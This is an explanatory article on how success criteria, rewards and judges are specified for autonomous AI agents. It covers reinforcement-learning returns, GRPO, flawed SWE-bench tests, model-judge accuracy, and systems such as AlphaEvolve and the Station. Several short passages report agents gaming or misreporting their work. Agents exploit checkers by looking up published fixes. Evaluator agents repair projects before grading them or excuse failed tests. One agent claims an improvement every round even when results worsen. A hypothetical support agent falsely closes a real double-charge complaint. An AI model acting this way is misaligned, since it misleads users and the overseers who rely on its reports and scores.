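# Specifying success criteria and rewards for autonomous AI agents in open-ended environments

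## What does it mean to specify success for an autonomous agent?

An autonomous AI agent is a system, now usually a large language model connected to software tools, that works through many steps without a person directing each one. It may search files, run programs, send messages or operate a website, and it chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. Because nobody approves each step, the work has to be judged by a success criterion, which is a rule for deciding whether it has succeeded, failed or improved. The criterion can take the form of a program that tests the result, a person's verdict, a grade from another model, or the agent's own statement that it has finished.

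A company might use an agent for customer support. Each customer request opens a ticket, a record that stays open until someone closes it. The agent reads the ticket, looks up the customer's account, perhaps issues a refund, writes a reply and closes the ticket. It is hard to choose a rule for judging whether the agent has provided good support, even though almost everyone would agree on what good support looks like.

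### Agents, rewards and returns

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that interacts with an environment, the world outside the agent. At each step the agent takes an action, receives an observation from the environment, and uses it to update its internal state, which is its working record of the situation. The policy is the rule that chooses the next action based on this state. For the support agent, the environment consists of the ticket system, the account database and the customers. Its actions include refunds, replies and database queries. The policy is the language model, together with the software that feeds it text and carries out its commands.

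A reward is a number that the agent receives for what it did. Murphy writes it as R(s, a), a function of the state s and the action a. One reward covers one step, whereas agents work over many, so the theory adds the rewards up. The return from step t onwards is the discounted sum

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1, and the sum runs to the last step. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, "expected" because the environment may respond to the same action in different ways.

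The discount factor γ keeps the sum of rewards finite when there is no last step, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours speed. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99 and a single reward of 1 at the end, an agent that finishes in 15 steps gets a discounted return of 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps gets about 0.84. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Choosing γ is therefore part of defining success. With a low enough γ, a quick reply that closes the ticket is worth more than a longer exchange that finds the fault and gets a larger reward later.

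The designer also chooses when to stop counting rewards. An episodic task ends when the system reaches a terminal state, after which a new episode can begin. For a continual task, which may go on forever, the theory uses the average reward instead of the sum. A company could treat each support ticket as an episode or the whole support desk as one continual task. If each ticket is an episode, a customer who comes back a week later with the same complaint belongs to a new episode, and the total reward for the old one does not change.

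The formalism also leaves open where the reward comes from. In Murphy's general model, the agent computes it internally by comparing its state with its goal. In the Markov decision process, a simpler and very common model in which the agent observes the full state of the environment, the environment provides the reward. The formula for the return is the same either way, but the difference matters in a deployed system because an agent that computes its own reward is evaluating its own performance.

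The full state of the environment usually can't be observed either. The support agent can read the customer's message and the account records, but it can't directly check whether the customer's problem has gone away, which matters most. Nor can a program that computes rewards from the same records. Rewards therefore tend to be based on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome people want, such as the ticket's status field.

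### Training, selecting and stopping

Developers use success criteria in three ways. The first is training, the use described in reinforcement learning textbooks. A learning algorithm uses the record of observations, actions and rewards to adjust the policy's parameters so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. In a language model these parameters are the weights, so the changes affect its later work, including tasks to which the criterion never applied.

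Selection does not change the model's weights. One or more agents make several attempts, and the criterion determines which to keep. The original version of Station, a research environment for groups of agents, worked this way. Its output was the highest-scoring algorithm the agents had found (Du and Chung, 2026, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*). The gain from selection can be large. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. This probability rises with k, so even an unreliable agent becomes useful if something can recognise the correct attempt. A support agent could draft several replies and send the one with the highest grade, but it could not issue several refunds and keep only the best. Customers expect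 an agent to work every time, so for agents that deal with them, Anthropic recommends a stricter measure, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

The remaining use is to decide when the agent may stop. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gained a command for this in April 2026. A user sets a goal, and Codex keeps looping until it judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget, a cap on how much text the model may process (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* calls the goal a "completion contract". Codex must check the objective against evidence such as test results, logs or changed files before marking the goal complete itself. Reaching the budget does not count as completion.

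Claude Code, Anthropic's corresponding product, has a command of the same name but uses a second model to decide whether the completion condition has been met. After each turn, the second model receives the condition and the conversation so far, and returns a verdict of met, not yet met, or impossible. It doesn't run commands or open files, so it can rely only on what the working agent has brought into the conversation. Users who want a firmer check can attach a script that runs whenever the agent is about to stop. Without either check, Claude stops when it judges the work done.

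These uses make different demands on a criterion. Selection needs only a ranking, which can identify the best of ten replies even if all ten are poor. Stopping needs a threshold, because the agent must either carry on or hand over its work. Training needs scores that differ between attempts, because an algorithm can't learn which attempts were better if they all earn the same reward. "All tests pass" is therefore a good stopping condition but a poor reward for a task on which the agent has never passed all the tests. A faulty training reward can also do more damage than a faulty stopping rule, which spoils only one job, because the trained model may go on to do thousands.

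### The written goal, the enforced criterion and the wanted outcome

A language-model agent's written goal is the one people give it in words. For example, a support agent's prompt might tell it to resolve the customer's problem politely and within company policy. The enforced criterion is whatever actually produces the score or ends the run, such as a program that checks whether the ticket's status is "resolved". The wanted outcome is that the customer's problem is solved at a cost the company accepts.

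*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adopts Ortega and Maini's distinction between an ideal specification, which captures the designer's intention, and a design specification, which the designer builds into the system. Misspecification is a mistake that makes the two differ. For agents that follow written instructions, the prompt is worth treating separately, because it can contradict the grader even when the designer's intention is clear.

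METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Anthropic reports that the instructions for several tasks in METR's benchmark were to optimise to a stated score, while the grading required agents to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line, had a related fault. A task could require a script without specifying a file path, even though the tests checked only one path. A low score on such tasks is weak evidence about the agent until someone has compared the instructions with the grading.

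The enforced criterion can also differ from the outcome people want. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy while working on a flight-booking problem in τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and the benchmark recorded a failure. Anthropic holds that the model had found a better solution for the user. That may well be right, but an airline that had written the policy might also count it as a failure. A support agent serves at least two parties, the customer and the company, and they may want different outcomes. The opposite mismatch, in which the agent scores well without achieving what the criterion's designers meant it to measure, is called reward hacking.

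*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the gaps in rewards to the gaps in economic contracts. Contracts leave out contingencies because thinking them through and drafting the clauses is costly, and rewards leave out things designers want because engineering and design are similarly costly. A designer may also leave things out deliberately. If she has little data from the real setting but plenty from a simulation, she may train an agent on only some of what she cares about, to avoid distorting what it learns. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies a further difficulty, which more effort would not obviously remove. The things people want differ in kind as well as in weight, and rewards become open to exploitation in the step "from a conceptual goal to a set of enforceable heuristics". Courtesy, accuracy and cost have no common unit,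 so a designer who combines them into one reward has to make up how much each is worth relative to the others.

Careful writing closes part of the gap. OpenAI's guide gives "Improve performance" as an example of a weak goal. A strong goal specifies the measurement to improve, the benchmark that will prove the improvement and the tests that must keep passing. If response times fall below the target but the correctness tests fail, the goal is still unmet. The guide also advises users to state which files and tools the agent may use, how it should choose its next attempt, and when it should give up and report what blocked it. All of this requires a finish line that someone can describe in advance, and OpenAI tells users not to set a goal when the finish line is vague.

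### Open-ended tasks and open-ended environments

Many worthwhile tasks have no such finish line. Du and Chung call a task open-ended if it has no well-defined, objective metric for progress or for the scientific value of the results. An agent on such a task can still form hypotheses and run experiments that support or refute them, but it has no agreed way to tell whether a true result is worth having. Their example comes from interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A list of every weight and computation in one circuit of a network describes that circuit accurately, yet researchers generally value it much less than an insight into how the circuit works.

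An open-ended environment is one where agents can choose among many activities and nobody has fixed an end state. In Station, agents pick their own research directions, run experiments, publish papers in an internal archive and write to one another, in any order they like.

Either kind of openness can occur without the other. If a program can compute the quality of a mathematical construction, agents in an open world can search for one by any route and every candidate still gets a score. Until the work of Du and Chung, researchers had evaluated Station only on tasks with explicit metrics. Researchers can also apply a rigid procedure to a question that has no metric. AI Scientist-v2 directs its experiments through a tree search, and in Codex Multiagent-v2 a root agent delegates work to sub-agents. Du and Chung classify these systems as using predefined pipelines or central coordination, and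 gave them the same unscored research questions they gave the agents in Station.

Open environments and open-ended tasks also have different practical consequences. An open environment has no natural terminal state, so something outside the work, such as a time limit, may have to end the run. An open-ended task provides no basis for selecting the best result. When Du and Chung applied Station to unscored questions, it could no longer return its highest-scoring algorithm, and they added an agent that gathers the findings into a report. With the same tools, the support agent could be asked to "close this ticket", which has a checkable end, or to "make our support better", which is open-ended even if the agent can only read tickets and write replies.

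### Three definitions of success for the support agent

Even for ordinary tickets, the company can define success in different ways. It could use a ticket counter, a program that adds one whenever the agent closes a ticket. This is easy to run and gives the same answer every time, but it counts a brush-off the same as a solution. Anthropic outlines a fuller criterion for a refund request: the database must show the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed, the agent must have verified the customer's identity, the conversation must stay within a set number of turns, and a language model grades the tone. Each addition brings the criterion closer to what the company wants, though most still concern the company's own records.

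Alternatively, people could decide whether the agent succeeded. Customers know whether their problem has gone away, but they may be happy with a refund that company policy forbids. A supervisor knows the policy but may know little about what happened to the customer afterwards.

The company could also accept the agent's self-evaluation, which is its own verdict on whether its work succeeded. Self-evaluation is available even when no program or person can judge the work, but the verdict can be wrong. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent ends its session by announcing that it has booked a flight, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

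The definitions can give different results for the same ticket. Suppose a customer writes that the company has charged her twice. The agent replies that the second charge is only pending and will disappear within days, reports the problem as resolved and closes the ticket, which raises the counter. A supervisor who reads only the reply finds it polite and plausible. But the second charge was real, so the customer writes again the following week. This opens a new ticket, and the counter will rise again when the agent closes it.

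## Who decides whether an agent has succeeded, and what can each judge see?

The supervisor who approved the reply about the double charge judged sensibly, given that she had read the reply but not the customer's bank statement. A program that queried the payment records would have found the second charge, but it could not have checked whether the reply was polite. Judges also differ in cost. A company can afford an expert's opinion on one important job, but training an agent may require judging many thousands of attempts.

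### Programs that check the result

For coding agents, the usual external checker is a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. Many of these tests come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone who fixes a bug there submits a pull request, a proposed change that often includes the repair and new tests for it. Binghai Wang, Chenlong Zhang and colleagues describe in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) how Alibaba's Qwen team turns pull requests into training tasks. Software separates the repair from the tests, restores the project to its state before the repair, and builds an isolated copy in which a single script runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The script must fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. If it doesn't, another agent reworks it. The agent in training then gets the bug description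 and the broken code, and its reward is the script's result.

Such a script takes few resources to run and needs no person. But it checks only the behaviour the tests exercise, so code that works on the tested inputs and crashes on others will pass.

When an agent writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The main risk is that someone mistranslated the theorem from ordinary mathematics into the formal language, because a valid proof of the mistranslated theorem still passes. The checker also doesn't assess whether the theorem was worth proving.

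Agents that operate phones, websites or desktop computers often face a final-state check, in which a program searches the environment after the agent stops for a required condition, such as a reservation in the database. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a computer, criticises this approach because it ignores how the agent reached the final state. An agent that cancelled someone else's reservation to make room could pass, unless whoever wrote the check had anticipated that. *OSWorld-Pro* instead has a model judge identify the subgoal that each of the agent's steps serves and decide whether the step made progress towards it.

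### How a verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model directly on a checker's verdicts. In one common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the agent makes several attempts at the same task. The checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group:

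Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Aᵢ is the advantage. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing attempt about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing ones less likely. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group.

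In this simple version, the advantage applies to the whole attempt, so an agent that makes thirty pointless edits before fixing the bug gets the same credit for those edits as for the fix.

The algorithm treats wrong verdicts the same way as correct ones. If one of the six failing attempts was actually correct but named a function differently from what the tests expected, the algorithm still assigns it −0.58, and the model becomes less likely to write that solution again. This is a false negative. In a false positive, an incorrect solution passes and training reinforces it. Some false positives happen by accident because the tests check too little. Others happen because the agent exploited the checker, for example by looking up the published fix.

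### Checkers that fail correct work

False negatives are common even in test suites that experts have reviewed. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 coding tasks taken from real bug reports. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks and discard the faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the remaining tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

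In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution with any other function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that the description left out. The original pull request for one such task fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three even though the description covered only one.

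The 59.4% figure can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be more common. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks and found faults in about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. Even 16% is large compared with the six-point rise in the best score, from 74.9% to 80.9%, over the previous six months.

Flawed tests also favored models that had seen the answers. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from the software's release notes. A pass on such a task partly reflects what was in the model's training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

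That recommendation lasted until July 2026, when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post by an outside auditor, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because a broken task can still be solvable.

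Some of the Pro tests had the opposite fault and accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the benchmark, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory.

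Checks on web agents have a similar weakness. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts review 1,302 trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's observations, reasoning and actions, and compared the experts' labels with the results of the benchmarks' own rule-based checks. Experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes (the checks' precision), but the checks passed only 55.9% of the trajectories that experts considered successful (their recall). For example, an agent can fail because it finds a valid listing on a shopping site other than the one the rule's writer had in mind. The agents in this experiment are now old, but newer ones would have the same problem with the same rules.

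Developers can check for bad tasks before training on them. The Qwen team gave an agent access to each task's code and tests and had it decide whether the description was clear and whether the tests matched it. The agent's answers agreed well with human labels on the first question but noticeably less on the second, which requires working out what the tests cover. Bad tasks were much more common among those a model had never solved than among those it often solved. A developer who assumes that unsolved tasks are just difficult will therefore train on some with untrustworthy rewards. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two versions of SWE-bench but made little difference on a third, SWE-bench Verified.

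### People who compare two answers

People can judge qualities that no test covers, such as tact. They are less good at giving consistent scores, because one reviewer's seven may be another's five. Preference methods avoid this by asking a reviewer which of two outputs is better. A reward model, usually a language model altered to return a single number, then learns scores that fit the choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

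P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs. Suppose the support agent drafts two replies about the double charge. Reply A offers to check the account, and reply B assures the customer that the second charge is only pending. The reward model currently gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a reviewer will prefer A.

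Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the reviewer's choice. If she picks A, this loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, and training slightly widens the gap between the scores. If she picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training narrows the gap by a larger amount. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score replies that no person has read, and these scores become the rewards for training the agent. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the agent's outputs become less like the original model's, partly because the reward model was trained only on the kinds of outputs that reviewers compared.

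The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a reply is good enough to send. The scores also combine the preferences of all the reviewers. If half of them like short replies and half like warm ones, the two styles end up with similar scores, and the company can't tell from the scores that its customers want different things.

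The reviewer's limited view also affects the reward. If she doesn't know the second charge was real, she may well prefer B because it is reassuring and closes the matter. The reward model will then learn to score unfounded reassurance highly.

### Experts who grade long work

An expert can compare two short replies in a minute, but comparing two financial models of a merger could take most of a day, and knowing only which model the expert preferred would reveal little about what was wrong with the other. For long work, experts therefore tend to use a rubric, a list of separate criteria that the work either meets or does not.

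In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected expert grades for 24 tasks from BankerToolBench, a benchmark of junior investment bankers' work. Each task takes a banker about five hours and produces spreadsheets, slides or reports. Each rubric has 67 to 128 criteria. For some, the grader only checks that a figure matches its source, while for others the grader must recalculate it. Two practising bankers graded the files independently and agreed on 92.1% of the 2,464 criteria. A senior reviewer settled the final labels.

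Part of that agreement would have come about by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The agents met 66.3% of the criteria. Two graders who marked criteria as met at that rate without opening the files would agree about 55% of the time, which gives a κ of (0.921 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or 0.82. A κ of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

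Dücker and colleagues paid the bankers at or above market rates, so their annotation budget covered only 24 of the benchmark's 100 tasks. The agents' work on those 24 tasks cost $14.36 in model fees. At the bankers' rates, experts can check other judges, but they can't grade every attempt in a training run.

Experts disagree more when they have to give one verdict on a whole task, and roughly one verdict in nine depends on who is grading. In the experiment by Lù and colleagues, two annotators agreed 89.3% of the time on whether a web agent had succeeded. For phone agents, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports average agreement of 88.4% between pairs of graduate students before they discussed their differences.

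### Models that grade with a rubric

A model judge can apply the same rubric to every attempt, but how well it does so depends partly on the material it receives. Dücker and colleagues compared four designs. AutoRubric reads the agent's full record, including its commands and their outputs, but never opens the finished files. Archipelago compares the folder before and after the work and extracts the text of the documents that changed. Agent-as-a-Judge follows a set workflow for finding and reading files. Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues built, is an agent with a terminal that chooses which files to open and what to run for each criterion.

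When software converts a spreadsheet to plain text, a total that a formula calculates may look the same as one that the agent typed in by hand. A judge that reads only the text can confirm the number, but it has to open the spreadsheet itself to tell whether the total will update when a banker changes an assumption.

A judge that marked every banking criterion as met would be right 66.3% of the time but would catch no mistakes. Dücker and colleagues therefore scored judges on how well they found unmet criteria, using F1, which is high only when both precision and recall are high. The judge Gandalf, running on Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.864, compared with 0.852 for the strongest existing judge, and cost a fifth as much. The saving is more impressive than the small gain in F1. On a second set of tasks, involving personal productivity software, Gandalf scored 0.955 and the best alternative 0.934.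 Of the other judges, Archipelago did well on the banking tasks but fell behind on the productivity tasks, while AutoRubric did the reverse. The productivity tasks are the better test of Gandalf because its builders based its design on banking rubrics, but they have not released those tasks, so others cannot repeat the result.

Rubrics can also substitute for running code. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent explores a software project and writes a rubric for the repair, and a model judge uses it to grade each proposed repair without running any tests. This method picked out good attempts on SWE-bench Verified better than the alternatives it was compared with. It is still unclear how well the rubrics would work as a training reward, when the agent would have an incentive to find their gaps.

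### How often model judges agree with people

Several research groups have compared model judges with human graders on agents' work. *iPrefBench* (2026) and *iOSWorld* (2026), two benchmarks for phone agents, test their own judges this way. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses judges to grade agents' explanations of how parts of a neural network work. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a model labels what an agent is doing at each step, such as planning or retrieving information.

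| Study | Human labels | Agreement with the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 931 phone-agent trajectories | 76–91% on success, depending on the judge |
| *iPrefBench* | 100 phone-agent trajectories | 97.0% on tasks (κ = 0.94), 95.7% on criteria (κ = 0.89) |
| *iOSWorld* | 128 phone-agent trajectories | correlation of 0.85 between rubric scores |
| *Circuit Explainers* | agents' explanations of circuits, two annotators | κ = 0.86 on task accuracy, 0.48 on soundness of the validation plan |
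| *Behavioral Traits* | 56 steps from 8 trajectories, one annotator | κ = 0.43 on retrieval, 0.22 on planning, 0.11 on grounding |

The judges do best at deciding whether a task or criterion succeeded, and much worse at assessing the quality of a plan or the nature of a single step. People also agreed less with one another about whether validation plans were sound, so the low figure there may be due as much to a vague question as to poor judging. The step labels cover only 56 steps and come from one annotator, which is too little data to support a firm conclusion. The highest figures, from *iPrefBench*, are based on 100 trajectories with one annotator each, so they can't show how closely two people would agree on the same trajectory.

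Wang and colleagues offer the broadest evidence on phone agents. They ran six judging methods on five models. The best combination used a simple judge of their own, which receives the task, the actions and a sample of screenshots. It reached 90.9% agreement with labels that the annotators had settled together. More elaborate methods did not reliably do better. Human disagreement limits how high such scores can go, but the 88.4% agreement between individual annotators is only a loose guide to that limit, because the judge was compared with jointly settled labels.

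Two judges with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined the cases in which at least four of five existing methods were wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the model, 30 of 48 such errors were successes that the judges rejected. Often they relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 errors were failures that the judges accepted. In one, the agent found a car park, but the task asked for the nearest one.

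A judge's false positives may do more harm in training than its false negatives. Wang and colleagues trained the same phone agent with four different sources of reward. Its best success rate on a set of easy tasks was 54.6% with a rule-based checker, 45.4% with GPT-5-mini as the judge, 42.6% with GPT-5.2 and 39.9% with Qwen. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, at 88.8%, but GPT-5.2 accepted fewer failures as successes, and the agent trained with it did better. Wang and colleagues call this result only suggestive, and the two agents tied on the full task set at the end of training. The rule-based checker's lead should also be discounted somewhat, because a checker of the same kind measured the final success rates.

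Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, summarise earlier findings that model judges also have biases, favouring answers in certain positions, longer answers, and answers similar to their own. The last bias is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own writing. Most of this evidence comes from short answers, but it is a good reason not to let the model that wrote a support agent's replies also grade them. Grading with a second model gives some protection but does not rule out errors, because 22 of the stubborn mistakes that Wang and colleagues found occurred with both GPT-5-mini and Qwen.

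### Four rewards for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* covers the widest range of judges within one field. The Qwen team tried tests, rubrics, users and an evaluating agent as sources of reward for coding agents. It assessed how cheaply each can be used at scale, how much of the user's intention it captures, and how well it holds up as the agent improves. Tests are cheap and hold up fairly well, but capture little of the intention. Model judges capture more at low cost, but a stronger agent can learn to exploit them. Expert review captures the intention well and holds up as the agent improves, but is too expensive to scale. The team used each reward on a different type of task, so the results don't show which would work best on the same task.

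The team used tests to judge repairs to existing software, with the filtering described above. Website code can run without errors and still look terrible, so for websites the team used rubrics averaging 26 items per task. A judge that received the source code and screenshots ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91. But when comparing two individual websites, it agreed with people only 34–41% of the time. Ties may explain some of this, but the gap matters because a training reward has to be right about individual attempts, not just the overall order that a leaderboard needs.

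The team then built a judge that uses the website. A model plans a series of clicks, scrolls and form entries, a browser carries them out, and the judge grades a recording of the session alongside the code. Unlike static screenshots, the recording can show whether a menu opens. The team had a model produce four versions of each site, kept those that this judge favoured and trained the model on them. The model's score in the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

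Users were the third source. The team collected 125,528 sessions in which the company's software engineers used a coding assistant in their daily work. Users seldom give a score, but a reply such as "no, revert it" shows that they are dissatisfied, and repeating a request in different words shows it less clearly. A model judge labelled each reply as positive, neutral or negative. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, since satisfied users mostly move on to the next request. The labels also recorded whether a complaint was fair, because a user may reject work that did exactly what they had asked.

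Discarding the work that users disliked made the trained model worse. It averaged 37.2% on three coding benchmarks, compared with 41.8% when it learned from everything equally, presumably because even a rejected session contains a lot of competent work. Training the model away from the rejected passages and towards the approved ones worked better. That model solved 59.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation, and scored 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8%. User feedback covers things that no sandbox contains, though here a model still had to interpret it. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) make the related argument, in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, that benchmarks can't replace field tests with real users.

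The fourth judge was an agent that evaluated entire software projects written from a description. It wrote a checklist of required functions, tested the project and gave it an overall score. The team compared its choices with the results of the projects' original test suites, which served as an approximate standard. Early versions often read the code without running it. Some repaired the project before grading it, or made excuses for failed tests. With better instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four projects 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%, but an even longer list of rules lowered the rate to 59.6%. The most accurate model in a later comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 70.4%.

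Even so, the evaluator was useful for choosing training data. A model trained on projects it approved scored 23.5 on a project-writing benchmark, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on as many randomly chosen projects. A model trained on all the projects, about twice as many, scored 24.8. The best evaluator also depends on the use. Qwen 3.7 Plus was much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro at picking the single best project (67.3% against 54.5%), but the projects that DeepSeek scored 8 or higher were slightly better on average.

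The team trained only its own models and measured some of the gains on internal benchmarks. The results support its claim that developers must match the judge to the task. The team also concludes, more broadly, that judges must keep improving along with the agents they grade. This is plausible given how the evaluators failed, but the experiments did not follow one judge and one agent over a long period.

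### The agent as its own judge

The last possible judge is the agent itself. Self-evaluation needs no test suite, reviewer or second model, and the agent may know things that the final files don't show, such as which approaches it tried and abandoned. But like the supervisor, it can't see what happens after it stops, and it has an incentive to report success if a favourable verdict ends the job or earns a reward. In an experiment by Park and Choi, an agent claimed an improvement in every round of work, including rounds where the outcome got worse.

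## How does a fixed criterion keep agents on task?

An agent that claims an improvement in every round can't use those claims to choose the best version. If an external checker scores each version against a fixed criterion, the agent can see which changes helped or hurt and go back to the best one. The scores also help it decide when to stop or change course, and they let several agents compare results and build on one another's work.

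### A loop that proposes, runs, scores and keeps

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, relies on a score throughout its search for better programs. In one of its test problems, circle packing, the goal is to fit a given number of circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps and with the largest possible sum of radii.

In each round of the search, the software picks an earlier program from its store, usually one that scored well, and a language model proposes a change to it. The software runs the changed program, which returns the centre and radius of every circle. An evaluation function then checks that each circle lies inside the square and that no two overlap. If the packing is valid, its score is the sum of the radii. The software stores the program with its score.

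Suppose the first program for packing five circles into a unit square puts one in the middle and one in each corner, all the same size. The largest radius that fits is about 0.207, so the score, which is the sum of the radii, is 1.036. The model then writes a second program that lets the sizes differ. The corner circles grow to 0.25, the middle one shrinks to 0.104, and the score rises to 1.104. A third program enlarges the middle circle to 0.11 and leaves the others alone. Its radii add up to more, but the circles overlap, so the attempt doesn't count.

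The loop can rank these programs without anyone understanding why the second packing is better. The varied sizes account for the gain of 0.068, because nothing else changed between the first two programs. If the model had changed five things at once, the score would have shown only their combined effect.

The score is less helpful for deciding when to stop. An agent working on a test suite is finished when every test passes, but for many packing problems nobody knows the largest possible sum. If the best score stays flat for a long time, the search may have found the optimum or may be stuck. Researchers can compare the score with the best earlier result, but that doesn't show how much improvement is still possible.

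In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. It slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23, matched the best on 36 and fell short on 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert who put in the time might have found any one of these results, which makes the breadth more remarkable than any single record. He also said that AlphaEvolve seemed to work better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this", for reasons the team doesn't understand. The criterion, which stayed the same, determined which programs survived but not how good the model's proposals were.

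### The Station: a score without a coordinator

In loops like this one, a central program chooses the baseline, asks a model for one improvement, scores the result and ends the session. *The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) compares this to a factory pipeline, in which the model never gains experience with the problem. Their environment, the Station, still scores results but has no central program, so the agents choose what to do next.

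Each run on a scored task had five agents: two using Gemini 2.5 Pro, two using Gemini 2.5 Flash and one using GPT-5. Time passes in ticks, and a tick ends once every agent has had a turn. The agents move between rooms, each with a different set of commands. At the Research Counter, they read the task, submit code and check a leaderboard. They write private messages in the Mail Room, hold open discussions in the Public Memory Room, and work through prompts they write themselves in the Reflection Chamber. An agent can visit several rooms in one turn.

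An agent stays until it decides to leave or reaches an age limit, such as 300 ticks. A new agent with the same underlying model then takes its place and either starts a lineage or joins an existing one. For example, an agent that joins the Praxis lineage after Praxis III becomes Praxis IV and can read its predecessors' private notes. Lineages preserve knowledge that would otherwise be lost each time an agent is replaced.

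Agents submit papers to the Archive Room, which preserves knowledge for everyone. Another language model, outside the Station, reviews the papers and decides which to publish, based on whether they have extensive experiments, conclusions supported by those experiments, and little overlap with earlier papers. A method can therefore be published without topping the leaderboard.

When an agent submits code for evaluation, software runs it and returns a primary score, secondary measures and any error messages. Agents can also run code that doesn't count towards the leaderboard, for example to find out what a trained network has learned.

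The circle-packing record came from combining the work of two lineages. Praxis III left its successor instructions to explore an optimisation method from the Verity lineage and to reproduce a search framework from the Cognito lineage. Praxis IV read Verity's founding paper in the archive, rebuilt its optimiser and used it to replace the one in Cognito's framework. The resulting program runs 1,024 short searches from different starting points, then refines the 32 best packings. Praxis IV could easily judge whether the combined program was an improvement because the same score applied to it and both of its sources.

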